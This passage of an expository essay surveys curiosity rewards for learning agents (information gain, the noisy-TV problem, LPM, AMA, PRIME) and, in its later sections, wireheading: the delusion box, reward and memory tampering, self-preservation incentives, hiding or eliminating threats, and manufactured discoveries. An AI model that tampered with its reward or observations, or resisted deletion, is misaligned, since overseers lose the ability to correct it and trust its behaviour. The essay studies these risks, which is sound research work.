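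The second condition is necessary because the posterior pools the answers from before and after the model is given the results. Suppose eight of ten answers are "true" both times. The share of "true" answers hasn't changed, but there are now twice as many answers, so the distribution is narrower and the surprise is 0.085 nats. If no answers are "true" afterwards, the surprise is 3.16 nats and the average belief falls from 0.75 to 0.41, so the hypothesis counts. If three are "true" afterwards, the average falls only to 0.55 because the earlier answers are still included, so the hypothesis doesn't count even though most of the new answers are "false".

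Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the observer. A tree search guided by this reward, which asks for the model's belief twice and measures the change, found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising hypotheses than other search methods. People with scientific training agreed with 67 per cent of the results it classed as surprising. That share was between 11 and 21 per cent when the reward came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

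The rate of new surprises hardly fell over the 500 hypotheses, which the researchers took as a sign that a longer search would keep making discoveries. But the rate could also have stayed high because the system gets each prior belief from the model without including earlier findings in the prompt. If one test shows that education raises income in the data, a slightly different hypothesis about education and income can be just as surprising. The beliefs start afresh each time, like those of the agent that forgot button B every night, so a steady reward doesn't show that the system is still learning at the same rate.

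Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) studied this flaw in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. They showed experts hypotheses that the original system had marked as surprising, together with the most similar earlier results. The experts judged those results informative about 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. The researchers then gave the language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53. The earlier findings removed about 54 per cent of the original surprises, but they also misled the model in some cases, which created new surprises equal to 16 per cent of the original number.

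Using the corrected surprise as the reward did not by itself lead to more discoveries. The reward influences which branch of the search the system extends, but the system then picks at random from a list of hypotheses it has generated for that branch. The researchers therefore also changed how it picks. The new version skips hypotheses on which earlier findings have shifted the model's belief by more than 0.2, removes near-duplicates, and prefers hypotheses unlike those already tested. It found about 31 per cent more surprises that remained surprising given earlier results. Much of this gain came from removing duplicates, since the gain was only 13 per cent over the original search with duplicates removed. The score may also somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same language model and the same retrieval of earlier findings both guide the search and judge its results.

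Even with the correction, these beliefs do not satisfy the assumptions of the proofs that information gain fades. The model's answers may not follow Bayes' rule, and each new hypothesis introduces a new prior, as it did for the agent that thought of a rival hypothesis every morning.

### Forgetting

The methods differ in how much of their past they use when they estimate a new gain.

| Method | Stand-in for the posterior | Experience behind each new estimate |
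|---|---|---|
| VIME | A separate Gaussian for each parameter | The last 100,000 transitions, in most tasks |
| PTS-BE | Ensemble, Gaussian process or similar model | All transitions |
| CIG | Ensemble of five networks | Stored transitions |
| AutoDiscovery (2025) | Repeated true-or-false answers | No earlier findings |
| AutoDiscovery (2026) | Repeated answers on a five-point scale | The 25 most similar earlier findings |

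In VIME, new transitions replace the oldest ones in the store. With batches of 5,000, a transition stays for 20 batches. The training objective compares q only with the original prior and the data now in the store. The network may keep some of what it learned from discarded data, but the objective doesn't require it to. If its predictions about that data drift, the agent's beliefs change again when it returns to a familiar place, and it earns another bonus.

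For example, an agent that remembers only its last 100 readings might alternate between two stones in different rooms, weighing one 100 times and then the other 100 times. By the time it returns to a stone, it has forgotten everything about it, so each visit brings another 2.3 nats and the reward never fades, even though the stones don't change. Over 10,000 readings it receives 231 nats, while an agent with a full memory would receive 8.5 nats from the same readings.

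A reward for relearning forgotten information is not exactly false, because the agent did lose the information and does regain it. But forgetting makes the agent uncertain again, much as the drifting weight of the dish of water did, except that here the agent changes rather than the world.

A model that is too simple has a similar effect. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the agent can represent only straight lines. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 for x between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 for x between 1 and 2. An agent that moves back and forth between these regions and trains mostly on recent data will keep changing the slope of its line and earn a bonus each time. If it kept equal amounts of data from both regions, the slope would settle at 2 and the bonus would fade, but its predictions would still be wrong in both regions.

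Storing everything helps only if the model can use it. When Agarwal and colleagues extended their language-model runs to 800 hypotheses, they tried giving the model every earlier finding instead of the 25 most similar. This took more than eight times as much text, and the share of hypotheses that still surprised the model was 6 percentage points higher.

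## Why random noise should not hold the agent's interest

An agent that forgets can keep earning reward in a world that never changes. An agent with a perfect memory can also keep earning reward from random noise, if its reward measures surprise instead of learning. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The agent finds a television that shows random pictures and stays in front of it because it can never predict the next one.

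The problem dates back to the beginning of research on artificial curiosity. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, which rewarded agents for prediction error and soon ran into trouble in random environments.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with and without a television. The agents started in the room farthest from the goal and earned one point for reaching it. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also got a bonus for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. When the maze had a television and the agents could switch it to a random channel, they learned drastically more slowly, although in some long runs they eventually reached the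 goal consistently.

One version of the agent in that maze measured prediction error only on features of the scene that its actions could affect. This well-known defence should exclude a television that plays by itself, but it fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then affect the screen.

### Why the gain from noise is zero

A screen of static is like button A, but with more possible results. If all hypotheses with nonzero weight assign the same probability to any given picture, the mixture assigns it that probability too, and Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged. The information gain is therefore zero for every picture, however improbable, and not just on average. This is why KL-KSA, as Orseau and colleagues put it, does not consider noise to be information.

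The converse also holds: KL-KSA is indifferent to a source only when its remaining hypotheses no longer disagree about it.

Noise also makes no difference when it arrives together with something useful. If half of a screen shows a map, the other half shows static, and all hypotheses assign the static the same probability, then the static multiplies ν(e) and ξ(e) by the same factor. That factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so the agent learns as much as it would from the map alone.

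Shannon-KSA's reward is −log ξ(e), with no other term to offset it. A screen that shows one of 1,024 equally likely pictures therefore gives 10 bits of reward per look, no matter how often the agent has looked. An action with at most 1,024 possible observations can't give a higher expected reward, because entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. If no other action has more possible observations, the agent never has a reason to leave. This happened in the AIXIjs test with a noise source.

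A weaker source of noise still traps the agent, but later. If the screen showed only fair coin tosses, worth 1 bit per look, Shannon-KSA would first go wherever it expected to gain more information per look. Once it had learned those places, it would return to the screen and stay there.

### Recognizing noise takes time

The argument for KL-KSA holds only if the remaining hypotheses already agree that the source is random and agree on its probabilities. Until they do, noise brings some information gain.

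Suppose a screen flashes black or white at random. The agent gives "random" a probability of one half and divides the other half equally among the 1,024 patterns that repeat every ten flashes. Each of the first ten flashes eliminates half of the remaining patterns and earns the agent 0.5 bits. One pattern is then left, with the group's full probability of one half, because the patterns together predicted the flashes exactly as well as chance. Each further flash has a one-half chance of contradicting this last pattern, so on average it is eliminated on the twelfth flash. Once it is eliminated, the reward is exactly zero. By then the agent has collected about 6.8 bits on average, all from learning that there was no pattern.

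An agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic cannot learn that the flashes are random. Each flash removes the hypotheses that predicted the other colour and scales up the rest by 1/ξ(e), so the KL gain is −log ξ(e), exactly the reward of Shannon-KSA. Random flashes therefore yield at least one bit of reward each on average. If the agent considers patterns of every length, some always match the flashes seen so far, and the reward never fades. The 2013 version of KL-KSA avoids this because its hypotheses include all computable stochastic environments, and a short program can describe a fair coin.

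Even an agent that is sure the screen is random may have to learn how often each picture appears. How long this takes depends on the form of its hypotheses. In the next table, the screen has 20 black or white pixels, so it can show about a million pictures, all equally likely. One agent treats the frequency of every picture as a separate unknown. Another assumes that the pixels are independent, so it has only 20 frequencies to learn. Both start with uniform priors.

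| Looks so far | Expected gain from the next look, separate pictures (nats) | Expected gain from the next look, independent pixels (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.22 | 0.00001 |
| 100 million | 0.005 | 0.0000001 |

After a thousand looks, the agent that treats each picture separately has barely begun to lose interest, because almost every picture is still new to it. Its reward does fade, as the theory requires, but a real camera has far more than 20 pixels, so the guarantee would be useless in practice for such an agent. The agent that treats the pixels as independent starts out more interested but loses interest much sooner.

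### Noise that differs from place to place

Many methods assume that noise is equally strong everywhere. A television in one room of an otherwise predictable house breaks this assumption.

If the agent weighing the stone on the unreliable scale assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 100, it shifts its belief too far after each reading. Its thousandth reading brings an average KL gain of about 0.05 nats, compared with 0.0005 if the variance were really 1. The reward still shrinks as readings accumulate, but it is a hundred times too large, so an agent that learns from its rewards would prefer this scale to an accurate one that would give it more information.

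The remedy is to estimate the noise separately for each situation. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with a network that has two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and a variance for that prediction. Training divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds a penalty for predicting a large variance, so the network gains by admitting noise only where its errors really are large. The reward is

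squared error − η · predicted variance,

averaged over all parts of the observation. They call the design an aleatoric mapping agent, or AMA.

If η = 1 and the noise at some place has a variance of 4, the reward there averages zero once the network has learned that variance. If the network still predicts a variance of 1, the reward averages 3 per step. The network can also make the opposite mistake and count errors it could learn to avoid as noise. The agent then gets no reward for a place where it could have learned something. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge this risk indirectly. They left a standard term out of the training objective after it failed to help, and suspected that it could absorb some epistemic uncertainty.

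In small grid worlds with four or six rooms and a television that the agent could switch on with one of its actions, an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored little, while AMA explored much more of the grid. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

### Sequences that hide a rule

Some sequences look random but follow a rule. Suppose a computer may be choosing the flashes with a pseudo-random generator, a short program that computes its whole output from a starting number called the seed. The agent knows the program and assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the generator, with every 32-bit seed equally likely, and 99 per cent to real randomness.

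Each of the first 32 flashes has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits. If the generator is running, about one of the 4.3 billion seeds still fits after those flashes, and each further flash that this seed predicts correctly doubles the generator's odds. After seven more flashes, the generator is the more likely explanation. An exact Bayesian agent thus needs only about 40 flashes to find the rule. But before the first flash, it expects to gain only 0.40 bits from all the flashes together, so it may well choose to do something else.

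A real computer would have to search for the seed by trying billions of possibilities, and if the seed had 256 bits, no computer could try them all. *Synchronizing to the Environment* states the general principle that regularities an observer does not see are "converted" to apparent randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that when the reward is prediction error, a poor learning method, too limited a class of models or an incomplete view of the world can trap the agent just as real randomness does.

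An agent rewarded for information gain can make the opposite error and leave too early. In the earlier example, a button that strictly alternated between heads and tails kept an agent's reward going forever, because the agent considered only a heads-heavy and a tails-heavy coin. If that agent also considers a fair coin, with the same starting weight as the other two, the reward fades quickly. The fair coin gives each pair of tosses a probability of 0.25, against 0.09 for either biased coin, so after ten presses its weight is 98.8 per cent and the agent has concluded that a perfectly regular button is noise.

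Any finite run of flashes fits some rule, so data alone cannot show that the flashes are random. How long the agent keeps looking depends on how much weight its prior gives to complicated rules.

### Rewarding a fall in the error

Schmidhuber himself addressed this problem in 1991 by rewarding learning progress, the fall in prediction error. Pure noise earns no reward because the error doesn't fall. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) developed this idea into a method for neural networks called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).

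LPM trains two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would have been in the same situation. After each step the agent receives

predicted log error of the old model − actual log error of the current model.

The agent stores its recent errors in a short queue and updates both networks at regular intervals. The error model always lags one version behind because the queue it learns from holds errors made before the latest update.

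If training halves the error from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. On a noisy television, the old and new errors are about equal, so the reward averages zero. Because the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new one, a fall from 0.0002 to 0.0001 also earns 0.69. If every update halved the error in a perfectly predictable place, the reward would therefore never fade, much as it never faded for the number whose binary digits arrived one at a time.

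Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least the information gain divided by a constant c, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, meaning that more reward implies more information. The inequality doesn't establish this, because it only guarantees a large reward for an informative observation. Resistance to noise requires that the reward for an uninformative observation be small.

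For example, an agent might have two hypotheses and be 99 per cent sure of the first. It can receive either of two equally large sets of data.

| Data | Information gain (bits) | Theorem's reward, times c (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^1000 times likelier under the first hypothesis | 0.015 | 10 |
| 2^10 times likelier under the second hypothesis | 5.6 | 9.9 |

The data that merely confirm the agent's opinion earn slightly more than the data that overturn it.

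The proof also rests on narrow assumptions. It requires independent Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, which excludes a television that makes only one room noisy. The reward in the proof averages the old error over all the networks that the prior allows, while LPM's error model learns from the errors of one network as it trains. Hou and colleagues concede that they can't easily analyse non-Gaussian noise, so they rely on experiments for that case.

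### How long it takes to escape

One of these experiments compared rewards without an acting agent. A network saw a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection and had to predict the next image. A 0 was followed by the identical image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used this test to show that AMA eventually rewards both kinds of transition equally, while plain prediction error keeps rewarding the random ones more.

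In the version by Hou and colleagues, LPM gave similar rewards for both kinds of transition from the start, and both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero and were higher for the random transitions until then, so an agent using AMA would have been drawn to the noise before eventually leaving it. A third method, EDT, rewards observations that are unlike those the agent remembers, and it kept giving higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

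The next test was a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 places to visit, and the agents had no task. In one condition, a wall of the middle room displayed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Over ten runs, LPM visited an average of 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in both conditions. The paper also ranks LPM first in the maze without noise, but its reported averages imply that LPM visited about 1,269 places there and EDT about 1,276. Across all three conditions, LPM led the second-best method by 7.6 per cent.

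Hou and colleagues made the clearest comparison of old and new methods in Mountain Car, where they gave the car an extra action that froze it in place and returned random observations. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached, over five runs per method. Random network distillation, one of the methods in the table, rewards an agent for reaching states where a trained network still poorly predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network.

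| Source of the reward | Cells reached without noise (%) | Cells reached with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Disagreement of an ensemble | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unlikeness to remembered states (EDT) | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Error on features the agent can affect | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

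LPM's exploration fell the least when noise was added, but without noise, four of the six competing methods, including one not in the table, explored more than LPM did. With noise, LPM led the ensemble by 6 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about 7 points.

The ensemble lost even though its reward should fade on noise. Its networks eventually all predict the same average picture and stop disagreeing, but they need many random pictures to get there, and the agent has to collect those pictures with steps it could have spent exploring. The method in the last row can't escape noise this way, because its error on random observations never disappears. A test of fixed length can't fully distinguish agents that escape slowly from agents that never escape, as the agents that eventually solved the maze with the television also suggest. AMA's low score is harder to interpret,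 because AMA explored poorly even without noise.

On three Atari games, each played with and without random photographs, LPM had the highest score in four of the six cases. With the photographs, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. EME, a bonus based on a learned distance between states, scored highest in Space Invaders without the photographs but scored zero with them.

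LPM also earned points within 20 million steps in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Its bonus shrank as the agent finished exploring the rooms it knew, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new region. A reward for learning should behave this way, though one game isn't enough to show that the bonus tracks information gain in general.

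### Making noise cost something

LPM and KL-KSA give noise a value of zero. A method from July 2026 makes it negative. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, want an agent that explores while it has something to learn and then settles where events are predictable. Their target is

(expected information gain) − λ · (average entropy of the noise).

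The penalty can make the agent stop pursuing things it could still learn. With λ = 0.5, the first press of button B is worth 0.53 − 0.23 = 0.30 bits, but after one result the next press is worth 0.21 − 0.23 = −0.02 bits. A third button that always gave heads would be worth exactly zero, so the agent would switch to it while still only 90 per cent sure of B's coin, whereas KL-KSA would keep pressing B.

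The working version, PRIME, is model-free, meaning that no network predicts the next state. It estimates information gain from visit counts and noise from how much the features of the next state vary. It also reduces or removes the penalty if the next four steps are likely to lead somewhere unfamiliar. Furutanpey and Dustdar also estimated information gain from disagreement among networks that predict future rewards, but those networks came to agree so closely that this second estimate shrank to about a ten-millionth. In practice, PRIME's estimate of information gain therefore comes from the visit counts alone.

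PRIME ran in two 10-by-10 grids, with 15 runs per method. In the first, six butterflies moved at random, and PRIME caught 3.47 per episode, compared with 3.26 for random network distillation and 2.29 for a random walker. The second was a fixed maze, where PRIME reached the exit in 79 per cent of episodes during its best 20-episode stretch, compared with 100 per cent for random network distillation and ensemble disagreement. By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4 per cent of episodes. The agent received no reward for reaching the exit, so it had little reason to return once the maze was familiar.

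The counts used the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, but not the butterflies' positions, so the designers had removed the random part of the world from the novelty bonus by hand. Neither grid had a lasting source of noise, since a butterfly disappears once the agent catches it. Furutanpey and Dustdar say that these worlds don't test active avoidance of noise, and they leave that test to later work.

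## Whether the agent would deceive its own senses

An agent may happen to find a distraction such as a noisy television, but an agent that could alter its own observations could make its own distractions, or its own rewards. In a 1954 experiment, rats neglected to eat to keep sending current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Researchers call the equivalent behaviour in AI agents wireheading. In the interview with Muehlhauser, published by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Orseau said that knowledge differs from reward because it "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". Whether that is true depends on which part of the environment the agent can manipulate.

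### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau studied this question with a thought experiment called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world responds to the action with an observation, the box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. They assume that the agent has explored enough to give the box's existence a probability high enough for their arguments to hold.

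A reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace its reward with 1, the maximum. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box has an expected reward per step of at least P. Not using it has an expected reward of at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the expected reward without the box. This upper limit generously assumes that a world with no box would always pay 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

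P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is two thirds for r̄ = 0.5 and 91 per cent for r̄ = 0.9. An agent that expected only 0.5 in a world with no box would switch at a lower probability, one half.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose two observations are enough to show success, but actually reaching the goal takes ten actions. Faking success saves eight steps, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(−8), or about 0.4 per cent.

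| Agent | What it makes the box show | When it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Maximum reward | By P = 1/(2 − r̄) |
| Goal-seeking | The shortest sequence that counts as success | By P = 2^(−steps saved) |
| Prediction-seeking | A predictable sequence | Once P exceeds 1/2 |
| Knowledge-seeking | Nothing for long | Not consistently |

The reward-seeker can change the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it still sees the world, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace what they see and so can no longer observe the world.

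The knowledge-seeker, Orseau's 2011 agent, tries to make its history as improbable as possible and so rule out hypotheses with the greatest total weight. Every hypothesis that includes a working delusion box predicts that the box will show whatever the agent programmed, so the output can't rule out any of them, whereas observations of the outside world can. The agent might try the box to find out whether it works, but then it has a reason to switch it off.

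### Testing the argument

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most are not full proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker is for an agent that already knows its environment but still tries to make its history improbable under the original prior. In their discussion, they extend the conclusion to a learning agent, which they expect to behave similarly.

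The two agents can choose differently. In the example of the lamp with eight possible wirings, a learning agent flips switch Q. Another agent already knows that the true wiring is the one where switch P works. It flips P, because the result leaves only one eighth of the prior weight.

The agent's unusual horizon also weakens the argument. If a few observations would reveal everything left to learn, the agent could stay in the box forever, just as it could put off pressing an informative button forever. The argument holds only if the world has so much to learn that the agent needs every step, or if the agent discounts later gains.

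A more general argument applies to KL-KSA, which seeks expected information gain. Suppose that all hypotheses agree on how the box works, and that the outside world can't detect the box's program, as Ring and Orseau assume. An agent that saw the original observation could then work out what the box would have shown. So for every plan that uses the box, a plan with the same ordinary actions but no box has at least as high an expected information gain. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory. The argument holds for learning agents, stochastic worlds and planning periods of any length.

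| Program in the box | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| Show the real result | 0.53 |
| Swap heads and tails | 0.53 |
| Half the time, show a fair coin toss instead | 0.12 |
| Always show heads | 0 |

The inequality shows that the box never increases the agent's expected information gain, but the box may leave it unchanged. Swapping heads and tails, for example, loses no information, so KL-KSA has no reason to prefer the real result. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, every program has an expected gain of zero, so its reward gives it no reason to avoid deceiving its senses. Even before then, that incentive may be tiny, and any convenience the box offered could outweigh it.

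If the agent's hypotheses disagree about the box, trying it is informative. An agent that thinks the box is equally likely to exist or not can gain one bit from a conclusive test, but only once.

Neither KL-KSA nor Shannon-KSA, which seeks improbable observations, gains anything from Ring and Orseau's delusion box, because the box applies a fixed function to each observation and a fixed function can't increase entropy. But if the box has its own source of randomness, an agent can use it as a noisy television, a source of unpredictable observations that would keep attracting Shannon-KSA but not KL-KSA.

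### Adding a task reward

Curiosity doesn't keep an agent from deceiving its own senses if the agent also seeks reward for a task. The agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of its view unchanged, so it would lose only the information that the reward itself carries.

That information can be enough to keep the agent from deceiving its own senses at first. Suppose button B gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and this reward is the agent's only evidence about the toss. The agent values one bit as much as one unit of reward, looks one step ahead and knows that the box works.

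| Tosses seen so far | Look at the real result: reward + information | Fake the reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 + 0.53 = 1.03 | 1 |
| heads | 0.82 + 0.21 = 1.03 | 1 |
| heads, heads | 0.89 + 0.03 = 0.92 | 1 |
| tails | 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39 | 1 |

After one tails or two heads, the agent switches to the box. It then gets no more evidence about B, so it never switches back. As long as the real reward averages less than 1, making information more valuable would only delay the switch, because the information gain fades.

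Inq's guarantee that its value approaches the best possible in every computable environment makes self-deception more certain. In a world with a delusion box, the best possible observed reward is a constant 1, so if the outside world gives less than that, Inq must eventually rely on the box.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

In their second setting, Ring and Orseau store the agent's program in the outside world, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast external computer runs the program. Each action now includes a proposed next version of the program, and each observation comes with the version that will run. The agent can therefore lose its ability to pursue its goal, which Ring and Orseau treat as a form of death.

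For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its program is still the original. This agent can stop exploring. If it comes to believe that an action would delete its program for one step, it never tries that action again, so it never discovers whether the danger has passed.

They then argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves like the survival agent. In their simplified case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always makes the box output zero. The original program sets the box to show maximum reward, so the agent gets maximum reward exactly when its program is intact. The survival agent gets its utility under the same condition, so the two agents have the same optimal behaviour.

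The knowledge-seeker also has a reason to survive, because it can't choose informative actions after losing its program. To show that it does more than survive, Ring and Orseau consider a related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. This second agent must stay intact to be surprised, but staying intact doesn't guarantee surprises, so it must also look for them. The argument supports their claim about the knowledge-seeker but doesn't fully prove it, because it concerns a different agent.

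For an agent that seeks information gain, survival is worth as much as the agent still expects to learn. Suppose an agent has one chance to pull a lever that would reveal one bit but might then delete its program, with probability p. If it survives, it expects to learn G more bits. It pulls the lever if

p · G < 1.

A knowledge-seeking agent with 100 bits left to learn will pull the lever if the risk of deletion is at most 1 per cent. With half a bit left, it will pull the lever even if deletion is certain. The reward-seeker's reason to survive doesn't fade, because the box gives it the same reward at every step.

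However, a knowledge-seeker may have a strong reason to survive while it still has a lot to learn. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and a knowledge-seeker could use the same methods. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments support this conclusion only with regard to self-deception, because an agent that sees the world accurately can still harm people in order to learn more.

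### Tampering with the reward calculation

The delusion box changes what the agent observes but leaves its beliefs and the calculation of its reward intact. In a real machine, the beliefs and the reward calculation are in memory that the agent might be able to access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory puts the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, whereas the computer that stores a general-purpose agent's rewards is inside it. The paper also cites evidence that frontier models can carry out weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios.

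Suppose an agent could overwrite the number that records its information gain with 1,000 bits. An agent like KL-KSA values actions by how much it expects to learn about the world, and it would expect to learn nothing from this one. But VIME passes its bonus as a number to a standard learning algorithm, which makes actions more likely if large numbers tend to follow them. If such an agent happened to overwrite the number, it would learn to do so again, just as it would with any other reward.

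Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves that a planning agent never replaces its utility function if it judges every possible change to itself by its current one. The agent's current policy is by definition the one that scores highest under that function, so no replacement could score higher. The proof assumes a constant discount rate and an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. It also assumes that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, so it doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's second setting.

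### Erasing knowledge to learn it again

An agent could also tamper with its beliefs. VIME can earn repeated bonuses by accident, because it discards old data. An agent could do so deliberately by learning about button B, resetting its weights to even and learning about B again. Whether this increases its total reward depends on how the reward is defined. In the table, the agent has seen two heads, resets its weights and then sees two more.

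| Step | KL gain (bits) | Drop in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the weights to even | 2.19 | −0.90 |
| First heads | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Second heads | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Whole cycle | 2.8 | 0 |

The KL version rewards any change in the weights, so it rewards the agent for relearning and even more for forgetting. Under the entropy version, a cycle of forgetting and relearning earns nothing, because the loss from forgetting cancels the gains from relearning. This holds only if the calculation includes the moment of forgetting. If the agent could reset its weights between measurements, it would earn 0.90 bits per cycle under the entropy version too.

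The formal definition of KL-KSA rules out the cycle in another way, by comparing future observations with what the agent would predict from its whole history. Erasing the weights doesn't change that history, so two more heads are no more informative than they would have been without the reset. A practical agent could imitate this by keeping all its data and recalculating its beliefs from them. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, Schmidhuber (2007) proposes that intelligent agents store every observation, and calls the data "holy".

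The stored data would then need protection too. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring study agents whose memory the environment can modify, and show that in some such environments only an agent that acts at random can behave optimally. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they go further and define intelligence for an agent whose computation takes place entirely within its environment, subject to the environment's limits of space and time.

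### Manufactured discoveries

An agent might also build something in the world that is rewarding to learn about, without tampering with its senses or memory. This objection arose in response to Schmidhuber's proposal to reward compression progress, which means finding a shorter description of the data an agent has already collected. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) gives the example of Einstein's general relativity, which allowed further compression because it compactly explained observations that deviated from Newton's predictions.

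Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, in a talk whose title connected it with curiosity, art, science, music and humour (The New Atlantis, 2009). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, replied from the audience that the way to maximize such a reward was to build a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. He recalled the exchange in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*.

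Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the stream looks random, and storing it takes about a million bits. Once the agent has the key, it can replace the stream with the key and a decryption program, which together might take 1,000 bits. The agent has then made about 999,000 bits of progress without learning anything useful. It can repeat this with a new key.

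In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) argues against the common reaction of proposing a simple design that supposedly makes advanced AI safe. More broadly, he argues that people who propose a goal for a powerful AI imagine the good ways of achieving it and miss the strange ways that score higher.

The encryption device would not work on an ideal agent. A perfect compressor would find the stream's description, which is about 1,000 bits long, before the device revealed the key, because a short program for the stream already exists. An ideal Bayesian that knew how the device worked would identify the key from about 256 bits of the stream, much as it could identify the seed of a pseudo-random generator, so revealing the key would give it no new information.

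Whether KL-KSA earns anything from learning a 256-bit key depends on its hypotheses. If it treats each key as a random draw from a known process, the key is only a temporary state, and learning it earns no reward. If each possible key belongs to a separate hypothesis, identifying the key earns 256 bits. Even then, an agent whose prior has finite entropy can't expect an unlimited total reward from new keys. Shannon-KSA would earn 256 bits from every new key, but it could earn as much by watching 256 coin tosses.

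The objection does work against agents with limited computing power, which includes every agent anyone can build. Time-bounded complexity, a measure used in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), makes the difference precise. It is the length of the shortest program that produces some data within a given number of steps. The shortest description of the encrypted stream exists from the start, but an agent without the key might have to try up to 2^256 keys to find it. Once the agent receives the key, it can find that description almost immediately.

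Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider a new object especially interesting if it makes older data easier to compress. A revealed key fits that description very well, and a scientific discovery can too, so compression progress alone can't distinguish a discovery about the world from a secret that the agent had a machine make.

They also prove that the chance of further compression falls exponentially as the gap since the last improvement grows. An agent that relied on this pattern would probably give up on an encrypted stream if the key was slow to arrive. But a device that revealed its keys quickly could keep such an agent interested, because each key would bring another improvement.

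A designer could try subtracting from the reward the bits that the stream added to memory. The whole cycle would then end with a loss of about 1,000 bits. But the agent would also lose reward for every other new observation, so it would do best in a dark room where nothing happened.

### Basing utility on a model of the world

A reward-seeking agent has an incentive to use the delusion box because its utility depends on what it observes. Hibbard proposes a utility function that depends on the state of the world instead. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then uses the model and its observations to estimate that state, and calculates its utility from the estimate.

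Hibbard tests the idea on two small worlds in which the agent can overwrite its observations, and in both the agent does better by not doing so. In one, three variables follow a repeating sequence, with a 1 per cent chance of an error at each step. The agent can observe two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can work out the third from the other two, but if it stops observing them, its estimate gets less accurate as errors accumulate. In the other, a visible variable takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent has to predict the next value. It can be sure of three predictions in four and must guess the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, the average drops to 0.5.

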